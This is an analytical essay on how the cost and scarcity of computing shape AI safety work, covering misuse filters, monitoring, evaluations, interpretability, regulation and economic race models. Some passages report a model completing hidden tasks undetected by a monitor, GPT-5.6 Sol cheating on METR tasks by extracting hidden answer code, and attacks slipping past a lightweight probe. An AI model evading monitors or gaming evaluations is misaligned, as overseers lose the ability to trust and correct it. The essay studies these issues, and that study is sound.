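False alarms may now be a bigger drawback of the filters than the computing they require. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, its filters blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that clearer rules and retraining reduced these blocks by about 85% that August. Paddo's *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) says that the hacking filters lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of technical computer work, by 5.1 points, although the tasks had nothing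 to do with hacking. The filters can also interfere with other safety work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to a weaker model.

Safeguards also need skilled people. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number working on the hacking safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Days after the launch, the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a reported way around the filters, and customers lost access for almost three weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that stopped the reported method more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless programming requests. In this case, the risk of losing a product pushed the company to accept more false alarms.

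### Whether other safeguards can become as cheap

The cascade saves the most computing when few requests look suspicious. Few people ask Claude about anything resembling a nerve agent, but many use it to write software, and the hacking probe sends any exchange it flags as related to cybersecurity to the second-stage classifier. Suppose that classifier needs 15% as much computing as the model for each exchange it checks. It would add 0.8% to the computing needed if the probe flags 5.5% of traffic, and 7.5% if the probe flags half. In the second case, a full data center would serve 7% fewer requests.

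Agents make screening harder because they read far more than they write and can spread a harmful task over hundreds of ordinary-looking steps. Anthropic gave extra weight to long agent tasks when it trained the hacking classifiers. However little computing a filter needs, it can screen only the conversations it runs on. In about 74 hours of outside testing, Trajectory Labs could not get a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but testers did complete attacks in four sessions with the help of another model.

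Monitoring a model for its own misbehavior still takes a large model. Anthropic's main system for checking records afterward uses Claude Opus 4.8, which replaced the weaker Opus 4.6. In a test that pushed Mythos 5.1 to complete hidden tasks undetected by this monitor, it still succeeded 14% to 22% of the time. If more capable models need more capable monitors, the overhead of monitoring may not fall as it did for the weapons filters. OpenAI's monitoring of its own models has an overhead of about 20%, which is also much closer to that of the 2025 filters than the 2026 ones.

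Classifiers also need clear labels. An early study of probes used about 70,000 prompts, half of them requests for help with biological weapons and half harmless. Even in biology, harmful and harmless requests can be hard to tell apart, because making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Manipulation and a model's hidden intentions are even harder to label, since the same sentence may be honest in one conversation and deceptive in another. Researchers can invent examples, but they have few confirmed real ones to test a probe on.

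### Whether cost decides which dangers get monitored

If some dangers take much less computing power to detect than others, a company short of it might monitor those and neglect the rest. Probes suit dangers that are rare, easy to describe and visible within one conversation, such as questions about weapons. They are less suited to detecting a slow campaign of manipulation.

Anthropic's choices give only limited support to this worry. It targeted weapons first because of the possible death toll, and it runs an expensive monitor of its own models' behavior. Its hacking filters leave out fraud and scams that involve no malware, but Anthropic says separate classifiers cover some of the excluded subjects. Commercial interests may also matter, since blocking attempts to extract Claude's reasoning makes distillation harder for competitors. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic initially hid its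 safeguard against work on advanced AI models from users, then apologized and made it visible.

A lightweight first stage can also miss misuse in a category that the company monitors. If an attacker can get the probe to classify an exchange as harmless, the exchange never reaches the stronger classifier. Cunningham, Peng and their coauthors warned about this because their tests used old attacks, made by people who were not trying to fool a probe. The later red-teaming addressed the problem for weapons questions, but every new use of a cascade needs the same kind of test. Anthropic could also look for what the probe misses by sending a small random sample of unflagged exchanges to the second stage. Checking 1% of them would add about 0.15% to the computing in the example above.

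## Evaluations and interpretability: costs and legal requirements

Anthropic's misuse filters became much cheaper to run, but testing new models is becoming more expensive because developers now release agents that can work on one task for hours. Some interpretability research is expensive too. Laws and company policies make it harder to skip safety tests, though they rarely specify how much testing a developer must do.

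### Why agents cost more to test than exam questions

To answer an exam question, a model may need a thousand tokens. An agent that tries to break into a practice network takes dozens or hundreds of steps, and at each one the model has to process everything that has happened so far. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, then n steps require:

tokens processed = 1,000 × n × (n + 1) / 2

That comes to 120,000 tokens for 15 steps and 465,000 for 30, so doubling the steps nearly quadruples the tokens. Real agents showed a similar pattern in *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark of scientific judgment, where raising the limit from 15 messages to 30 often more than doubled token use. Storing the results of earlier processing reduces the computation needed for repeated tokens but doesn't eliminate it.

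Testers also have to repeat each task. If an agent succeeds 30% of the time, a tester who tries the task only once will record that the agent can't do it 70% of the time. The chance that the agent fails five attempts in a row is 17%.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a large evaluation effort, based at Princeton University, that ran nine models on nine benchmarks. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, an average of $1.84 each. The average cost of testing one model ranged from $13 on the cheapest benchmark to more than $450 on the most expensive, in which agents operate websites. On that benchmark, two combinations of model and agent software differed in accuracy by only two percentage points, but one cost $171 and the other $1,577.

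The Princeton team estimated that running Claude Opus 4.1 on the website benchmark would cost about $20,000, half as much as the whole project did, so it tested a cheaper model instead. This is a documented case of researchers dropping a test because of its cost, but they were short of money, not energy or water, and the test measured general ability rather than danger.

### How a small budget hides ability

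Testers usually cap the tokens an agent may use on each attempt. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular raised that cap for hacking tasks. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that, for about 8% of the institute's tasks, models succeeded only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the cap raised the success rate by about the same amount. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could change whether it is judged safe to release.

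A cap affects long tasks most, because the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect using a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, the estimated horizon on hacking tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The larger budget also made progress over the past year look about 60% faster. A government that relied on tests with the smaller budget would underestimate both what models can do and how quickly they are improving.

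The effect depends heavily on the subject. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared the average scores of six models at commonly used budgets and at larger ones.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
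| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two programming and computer benchmarks are small partly because testers already use large budgets for them. On HealthBench, extra tokens hardly helped. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an exploit. Attackers can check their work in this way. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, so it is less certain than the others.

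*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found a similar difference within cybersecurity. Larger budgets raised scores on Cybench, a test of attacking skills, but did not meaningfully improve scores on a test of investigating attacks. If this holds more widely, evaluations with small budgets would understate a model's danger more than its usefulness to defenders.

More computing cannot solve some evaluation problems. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its time horizon, the length of task at which it has a 50% success rate, was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither number reliable. Repeating the same tasks would not have helped, because METR needed tasks that were harder to cheat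 on.

### The cost of one evaluation

A tester can estimate the cost of an evaluation with a simple formula:

cost = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

AISI's hacking suite has 71 tasks, and McFadyen and colleagues analyzed five attempts at each, or 355 in total. The table assumes an average price of $1 per million tokens and that every attempt uses its whole budget.

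| Budget per attempt | Total tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens | 0.9 billion | $890 |
| 10 million tokens | 3.6 billion | $3,550 |
| 50 million tokens | 17.8 billion | $17,750 |

These are upper estimates. AISI paid about $10 on average for an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens, and less than $60 for the most expensive one. At $10 each, the 355 attempts would cost $3,550.

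A large developer can easily afford this. Running 100 evaluations of this size, to cover several subjects and model versions, would cost at most $1.8 million, or 0.04% of the $4.1 billion that Anthropic spent on computing for research and development in 2025. A university or small nonprofit would struggle to pay the same bill.

The cost will rise as agents take on longer tasks. AISI estimates that an agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. At a billion tokens per attempt and the same price, the 100 evaluations would cost $35.5 million, or 0.9% of Anthropic's 2025 spending on research computing. That is still affordable, but it could matter to a manager who is short of chips.

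### What Gemma Scope cost

Interpretability research also requires computing power, and the amount depends on the method. The linear probes in Anthropic's filters need very little. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, a set of free tools for studying the company's Gemma models, needed far more.

Language models spread each concept over many of their internal numbers, called activations, and use each number for many concepts. Gemma Scope consists of sparse autoencoders, small networks that translate the activations into a much longer list of "features", nearly all of which are zero for any given token. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. Its training minimizes:

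loss = squared rebuilding error + λ × number of active features

The error term keeps the translation accurate, the other term rewards using few features, and the constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. Using few features makes each one more likely to match something a person can name. For example, one feature in Gemma 2 is active when the model processes idioms such as "raining cats and dogs".

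Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained more than 400 autoencoders for *Gemma Scope* (2024). The autoencoders cover every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, but only three of the 46 layers in the 27-billion-parameter version. *Gemma Scope* reports that training them took about 15% of the computing used to train the 9-billion-parameter model, not counting the computing used by a larger model that helped to teach it.

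By the standard formula, training Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion tokens took about 4.3 × 10^23 operations. The interpretability work used 15% of that, or 6.5 × 10^22, which is consistent with the paper's other comparison of over 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3. It is also about 3% of what Gemma 2 27B needed and 2% of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Interpretability can require a lot of computing relative to a small model's training and still use very little compared with the largest training runs. Covering every layer of a very large model would take much more.

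The team also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, roughly 20 million gigabytes. It calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again. Developers who are short of accelerators can therefore buy disks to avoid repeating the computation.

Each autoencoder is a fairly small job. One with 131,000 features took 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 tokens on eight of Google's older TPU chips, so 8 billion tokens would take about a day. Operators can easily fit such jobs around other work, but they can also easily postpone them, like the batch jobs in Phoenix.

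In December 2025 the company released *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a larger set for its Gemma 3 models that covers every layer of all five sizes, up to 27 billion parameters. The team also trained tools that follow a feature across several layers. The computing needed for the simplest version of these tools grows with the square of the number of layers, because each layer connects to every later one. Better software made the growth roughly linear, but the team still trained the version that spans all layers only for the two smallest models, which have 1 billion parameters or fewer.

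Other researchers can now use these tools without paying to train their own. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), for example, uses Gemma Scope 2 to study how fine-tuning changes a model. McDougall and colleagues hope others will use Gemma Scope 2 to explain jailbreaks and detect chains of thought that don't match a model's real reasoning.

The tools have been less useful than the team once hoped. In March 2025 it reported that simple linear probes detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* confirms that the team has "deprioritized fundamental research" on the autoencoders. A company can therefore cut an expensive line of interpretability research because a cheaper method works better. An outsider who saw only the drop in computing might wrongly attribute it to scarcity.

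### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups just days to test its latest models. Testing of GPT-4 had taken six months. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, who also said testing had fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One current tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less."

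OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can shorten testing. The Princeton team cut its evaluations from weeks to hours by running them on hundreds of machines at once. But automation doesn't address another of the newspaper's criticisms, that OpenAI had fine-tuned only older, weaker models to see how dangerous they could become.

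Most published testing periods since then have been short. miclchen collected them in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* from company and evaluator reports, using an AI model, and checked some of the entries by hand. The table shows how much time outside testers had or used.

| Model | Tester | Period |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
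| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

The three-week testing period for o3 suggests that "just days" did not apply to every tester. The list is too small and varied to prove a steady decline, and it leaves out the companies' own tests, which may last longer. But in 2026, the published periods for outside testers were still days long. Short periods can leave important questions open. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards.

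### Too little computing or too little time

We can tell these shortages apart by asking whether more machines in the same week would have allowed the test. More machines would not have been enough for Claude Opus 4.6, because Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment on the grounds that developing the experiments would have taken a significant amount of time. People also have to read logs, question experts and decide what a strange result means, and extra chips help little with most of that.

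Even a fully automated test has a minimum length. An agent that writes a million tokens at 50 a second needs 5.6 hours, no matter how many other machines are free. With enough machines, a tester could run all 355 attempts in the earlier example in that time. A tester who could run only ten at a time would need 36 rounds, or more than eight days. That is longer than several of the periods in the table, so a tester with too little computing power may not finish before a fixed launch date.

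The Financial Times account mainly describes a shortage of time, which its sources attributed to competition with Meta, Google and xAI. The "fewer resources" may have included computing, but the summaries do not mention chips or electricity. The article is therefore weaker evidence of a computing shortage than the account of OpenAI's 20% pledge.

### What the law requires

Four sets of rules make it harder for a large developer to stop testing.

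| Rule | Status | Main duty related to testing | Fixed amount of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; summarize risk assessments when releasing a model | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 72 hours | None |
| EU AI Act | Applies to new general-purpose models since August 2025 | Evaluate the most powerful models with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing | None |
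| EU code of practice | Voluntary; published in July 2025 | Give evaluators enough time, staff and computing | A guideline of 20 business days |

SB 53's main duties fall on companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. These companies choose their own tests but must follow the framework they publish. They must also report how much outside evaluators took part. A company that dropped a category of tests would have to change its framework and publish its reasons within 30 days. It could more easily cut the budget for each test attempt from 50 million tokens to 2 million, because the law doesn't require it to publish token budgets.

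California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earned in about 18 minutes at its April 2026 revenue. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with Anthropic's revenue, 3% would be $900 million, hundreds of times the cost of the 100 evaluations above.

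Only the EU code suggests how long testing should last. It says "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" (quoted by miclchen). All the testing periods in the earlier table are shorter. This does not prove that anyone broke the code, because it allows shorter periods in some cases and a company's own staff may have tested for longer. Signing the code is optional, but the guideline has some force because developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act.

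The code also calls for enough computing to run long evaluations and repeat them, but doesn't specify an amount. AISI's work suggests how a regulator could judge whether a computing budget was large enough without setting a fixed minimum. A developer could report results at several budgets, and if the success rate was still rising at the largest one, the regulator would know the test had not found the model's limit.

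### Company policies that change

Companies can revise their own policies much faster than legislators can change a law. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that an April 2025 revision stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Removing a category from a framework can reduce testing more than shortening every test. The revision also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

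Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy required evaluations for dangerous abilities at least every three months during training. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months, saying it wanted to avoid rushed work. That argument is reasonable, since two careful tests a year may reveal more than four hurried ones, but the change also halved the minimum frequency. In February 2026 another revision dropped a commitment to hold back more capable models until adequate safeguards were ready.

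Anthropic now also publishes dated safety goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. It describes them as "subject to change" but says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot meet it. In May 2026 it moved the deadline for part of a security research project from May 15 to September 30 because it wanted to spend the resources on more immediate security improvements. One kind of safety work thus took priority over another, and there is no sign that the resources went to products. Anthropic also decided not to set a new goal on data retention, saying it already had a major project on the subject.

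Anthropic does not commit in the roadmap to a number of tests, hours or chips, but one of its goals could change what testing requires. By January 2027 it wants an internal system that attacks its own safeguards and finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of people in its reward program do together. The system would probably use a good deal of automation, so it would depend less on skilled people's time and more on computing, and a shortage of chips or power would affect it more directly.

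## When dearer computing raises or lowers safety spending

Few laws set a minimum amount of testing, so AI companies decide how much to spend on most safety work. Higher computing prices make that work more expensive, but they also raise the cost of powerful models, which may be the hardest to make safe. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model these opposing effects mathematically in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. Airlines and nuclear plants have much longer safety records than AI companies, and those records show what real companies did when their profits or incentives changed.

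### The model

Several developers compete for one prize, worth 1. Each buys compute at a price r per unit and divides it between performance (an amount Xp) and safety (an amount Xs). Performance, p, depends on the first amount:

p = B × Xp^β

B measures how productive the developer is, and β how quickly performance grows with compute. If β is 0.5, four times the compute doubles performance. Experiments on neural networks support this kind of formula, but there is much less evidence for the similar one that the model uses for safety, s:

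s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

A is the productivity of safety work, and α is how quickly safety grows with the compute spent on it. The most important parameter is θ, which measures how much harder safety is to achieve as performance rises. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves s. If θ is negative, more capable systems are easier to make safe.

The number s gives the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster. Odds of 9 to 1 mean a 90% chance, or s ÷ (1 + s). In the basic version any developer can cause a disaster, so the chance that none does, σ, is the product of their separate chances. In another version only the winner can cause one. A developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of everyone's total performance. Its expected payoff is:

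payoff = σ × q − (1 − σ) × d − r × (Xs + Xp)

The first term is the prize, which a developer collects only if it wins and there is no disaster. The second is the probability of a disaster multiplied by d, the developer's own loss if one occurs. The third is the developer's spending on compute.

Jensen and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer can do better by changing only its own choice. They found no general formula, so they used a computer method that starts with a guess at each developer's choice, finds each one's best reply to the others' last choices, and repeats until the choices stop changing. They then checked each of their claims numerically at many parameter values. These checks are not proofs, and a claim could fail at values they did not try.

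### When a higher price lowers the risk

For identical developers, a higher price of compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. (The paper's introduction reverses this condition, but its analysis is clear.) If a developer multiplies both uses of compute by c, its safety odds change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a higher price makes the developer halve both uses. The odds fall by 16% if θ is 0.5, but rise by 41% if θ is 2, because the weaker model is then much easier to make safe.

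Developers can also change how they divide their compute. Each keeps buying for a given use until one more unit is worth no more than its price, which gives two conditions:

safety spending: r × Xs = α × σ × (q + d) ÷ (1 + s)

performance spending: r × Xp = β × σ × [q × (1 − q) − θ × (q + d) ÷ (1 + s)]

The table shows what happens to two identical developers when the price of compute doubles. Both α and β are 0.5, and d is zero, so the developers lose only the prize in a disaster. A is chosen so that each has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster at the starting price, which means the chance that at least one fails is 19%.

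| θ | Chance of disaster | Safety's share of compute | Money spent on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19% → 21% | 18% → 20% | Up 9% |
| 1 | 19% → 19% | 20% → 20% | No change |
| 2 | 19% → 16.5% | 25% → 21% | Down 11% |

Safety spending and safety move in opposite directions here. When θ is low, more expensive compute raises the risk, and developers spend more on safety to protect the prize. When θ is high, more expensive compute leads them to build weaker models that need less protection, so they spend less. An auditor who saw only that safety's share of spending had fallen from 25% to 21% would wrongly conclude that the risk had risen.

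In this example, a developer's own loss from a disaster affects the risk more than the price does. If each developer lost as much from a disaster as the prize is worth (d = 1), the risk at the original price would fall from 19% to 13% with θ at 0.5, and to 10% with θ at 2.

A newer model also suggests that raising safety's share of compute is a weak way to reduce catastrophic risk. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe when three developers race at full speed. Requiring each to raise the share of its compute that goes to safety from 5% to 25% lowers this chance to 54%. A common limit on the share that goes to capability research lowers it to 4%, mainly by giving safety researchers more time. Because the 75% is assumed, the comparison between the two policies is more informative than the percentages.

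### Cheaper compute for one developer

A government could also give one developer cheaper compute than its rivals. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy pushes the risk of disaster toward zero, because the rivals can barely compete and the favored developer can be careful and still win. This result assumes that the developer cares only about winning. A company that wanted more powerful AI for its own sake might spend the subsidy on performance instead.

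Smaller subsidies can do harm, and the best recipient depends on θ. When θ is high, so that safety gets much harder as performance rises, subsidizing the leader (the more productive developer) is better than subsidizing its rival, because a longer lead relieves the pressure to cut corners. At the highest values of θ in the paper's example, though, subsidizing nobody is safest. When θ is low and any developer can cause a disaster, subsidizing the leader is worse than subsidizing the follower, who would otherwise cut corners to keep up.

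Subsidizing the more careful developer reliably improves safety only in extreme cases. If only the winner can cause a disaster, and one developer thinks safety is far harder to achieve than its rival does, the subsidy should go to the more worried developer. If they disagree only a little, that subsidy may do more harm than good. The same is true if the careful developer's caution comes from having more to lose, because it will not compromise much on safety even without help, while its rival will.

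Scarce power acts like a subsidy to whoever already has a connection, as in the Texas pause. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Players also responded to their opponent's last move. They risked much less than a company does, but the result fits the model's prediction about followers.

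### How well the assumptions fit AI

The model assumes, realistically, that a developer can use the same compute for either purpose. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and calculates from the company's accounts that serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. Most of the rest went to research, model development, internal use and free users, so safety teams compete for chips with capability researchers as well as customers.

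The model leaves out people, although some safety work depends more on them than on chips, such as the experiments that Apollo Research had no time to develop for Claude Opus 4.6. If extra compute did almost nothing for safety, α would be close to zero, and more expensive compute would lower the risk whenever θ was above zero. Gan's race model falls in the middle, assuming that half of all safety learning needs no dedicated compute. As developers automate their testing, α should rise, and a compute shortage would then harm safety work more.

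Nobody has measured θ for AI as a whole, and it probably differs between safeguards. It seems lower for Anthropic's weapons filters than for the monitoring of AI agents, which may need stronger monitors as the agents improve. The model holds A and B fixed, although scarcity gives companies a reason to raise both. DeepSeek's designs raised B, for example, and Anthropic's cascade raised A.

Safety spending also depends on whether buyers will pay for safety. In the model, they choose on performance alone. Jensen and colleagues point out that customers would be unlikely to buy an unsafe self-driving car, and they represent such markets with a low or negative θ. Businesses that buy AI agents have a similar reason to pay for protection against deleted files or leaked data. They have little reason to pay for a filter that stops someone else from making a weapon, especially if it also blocks their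 own biology questions. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that build products on an AI model and face safety-related costs, which depend on how much they sell, on their own safety investment and on the model provider's. These companies may invest in safety to avoid those costs even if no customer pays extra, but only if they bear the costs themselves.

A power limit acts like an increase in the price of compute, but its effect is usually much larger. In the model, a developer with a fixed amount of compute divides it as it would if a higher price had led it to buy only that amount. With θ at 2, a limit that cut both developers' compute by 47% would have the same effect on risk as doubling the price of compute. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of an AI data center by only about 5% to 11%. Real power limits also arrive suddenly and affect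 some companies more than others. They leave a company with money it can't spend on more compute at the affected site but could spend on hiring safety researchers.

The effect of dearer computing on safety also depends on the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses once the number of firms passes a threshold. According to UChicago Harris (2026), more resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each then has enough to work on both speed and safety. Only a handful of companies build the most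 advanced models, so this is a reason to worry that scarcity will reduce safety.

### Airline profits and accidents

Economists have studied for decades whether airlines in financial trouble have more accidents. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compares accidents at 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 with each airline's operating margin (profit before interest and taxes as a share of revenue) in the previous year. Using the previous year's margin matters because an accident itself reduces profits. Rose also accounts for flight length, experience, foreign routes, Alaska's harsh conditions and changes that affected all airlines in a given year.

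An increase of 7.6 percentage points in the margin, a typical variation in the data, was associated with a 7.4% lower accident rate. For an average airline in the 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is fairly uncertain, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. The whole pattern therefore can't be explained by some airlines having good managers who achieve both high profits and safe flights.

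Small airlines seem to account for most of the effect. For them, the same increase in margin went with roughly 15% to 20% fewer accidents, while the largest airlines showed no clear effect. The difference is sharper in data from 1981 to 1986 on incidents, which are dangerous events that cause no serious harm. An extra percentage point of margin went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines and about 2% to 3% fewer at medium-sized ones. At large airlines, reports rose with profits. Companies have some discretion over what counts as an incident, so profitable large airlines may report more carefully.

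A later study by Madsen of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, described by BYU, found that airlines were safest when they were doing much better or much worse financially than in the recent past. Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, went with a 7% lower chance of an accident. If this is right, the risk is highest when a company is close to its target and a small saving could decide whether it gets there. Rose's straight-line estimate would miss such a pattern. Research into deregulated industries, reported by UW–Madison, also linked financial pressure with poor safety records, especially in air and rail, but could not clearly establish which caused which.

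Tight finances are also different from competition. US airlines faced more competition after the government stopped controlling their fares and routes in 1978, but Rose found no rise in accident risk afterward.

### Nuclear plants after deregulation

Around 2000, many US states opened their electricity markets to competition, and regulated utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies. A regulated utility could usually recover its costs through the prices it charged, but the new owners earned the market price for their electricity and nothing when a reactor was off. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

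Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes at the unsold ones. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affected every reactor. If unsafe events fell from 10 to 6 at the sold reactors and from 10 to 8 at the others, the method would attribute a drop of 2 to the sale.

At the sold plants, malfunctions that caused unplanned changes in power, fires and serious enforcement actions became less frequent, and workers' exposure to radiation fell. Such events are rare, so the size of each improvement is uncertain. The reactors also produced more. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found a 10% increase in operating performance, mostly because outages became shorter.

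Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods of this research. They found a much smaller improvement in emergency shutdowns, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded to their criticisms in *Comment* (2019). The evidence that deregulation made reactors safer is therefore weak, but neither side found that it made them more dangerous.

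Hausman (2014) suggests that the cost of an outage explains the result. A 1-gigawatt reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, worth $1.4 million at $60 per megawatt-hour. Most of the revenue lost in an outage is lost profit, because fuel is cheap and the reactor's other costs continue while it is off. A malfunction that shuts the reactor for a month would cost the owner more than $40 million in revenue, plus any repairs. Good maintenance prevents both these losses and accidents.

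Hausman cautions that the data cannot measure the risk of a meltdown directly, and that limited liability means the owner would not pay for all the damage from one. The incentive also depends on a regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant. An owner who expects to close a plant soon may skip repairs, because there are few future profits to protect.

### Why the industries differ, and what carries over to AI

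Rose studies how an airline responds to having less money, while Hausman studies how a plant's owner responds to having more to lose from an outage. A company can respond to both changes at once. An AI developer that is short of compute has less to spend on safety, but it also loses more if an incident takes its product offline, because each working chip earns more.

Inspection probably explains part of the difference. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at every operating US plant and can order a shutdown. Rose suggests that aviation inspectors may constrain the largest airlines more tightly than small ones, which would leave small airlines freer to economize. Large AI developers have publication and reporting duties, but no inspector routinely watches their work. If inspection is what kept large airlines safe in financially bad years, size will not protect safety budgets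 at the largest AI developers.

Reputation is a less convincing explanation for the nuclear result. Electricity is the same however carefully a plant is run, and households rarely know which plant theirs comes from. Passengers know which airline they are flying with, but they can't inspect its maintenance. AI users are in a similar position. They notice when a model refuses a harmless request or breaks their code, but not when its developer uses fewer tokens on a test.

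The nuclear comparison holds best for AI failures that stop the product, as the reported flaw in Fable 5's filters did, but a model that helps someone commit fraud can keep earning money. The airline comparison fits smaller developers better than the largest ones, which can raise billions from investors even while losing money. Nuclear operators and airlines also run machines whose dangers engineers understand fairly well, while AI developers keep releasing systems with new abilities.

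### When a company keeps a safety practice

A company that considers only its own interests will keep a practice if:

fall in the chance of a loss × size of the company's loss > compute used × value of that compute elsewhere + other costs

Suppose a monitoring program uses 1,000 chips all year, or 8.76 million chip-hours, and lowers the chance of a shutdown that would cost the company $2 billion by one percentage point. The program is then worth $20 million. If each chip could earn $2 an hour in other work, the program costs $17.5 million and the company keeps it. If a shortage raises that figure to $3, the program costs $26.3 million and the company cuts it, although the danger is the same. At either price, the company would keep a version that needed a tenth of the chips.

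The calculation includes only losses that the company bears. Fines, lawsuits and forced shutdowns add to these losses if someone outside the company can detect the lapse. A safety practice is also less likely to be cut if it improves the product, as maintenance does at a reactor. Work that depends mostly on people may survive a shortage of chips, but relying on people doesn't protect it when money runs short.

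The airline studies and the race experiment suggest that safety cuts are most likely at small companies with falling profits, companies close to a target and companies that have fallen behind a rival. A rule that binds every competitor relieves some of the pressure to cut. In Gan's race model, when one developer slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly, so slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule.

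Work to prevent rare catastrophes is the most vulnerable to cuts. Most of the victims would be outsiders, and no company could pay for all the damage. Even after years without a disaster, it is hard to tell whether the work was needed, and a company can cut it without any customer noticing. The model, the airline records and the nuclear data all suggest that companies will do too little of this work unless someone else can check it and stop the product.
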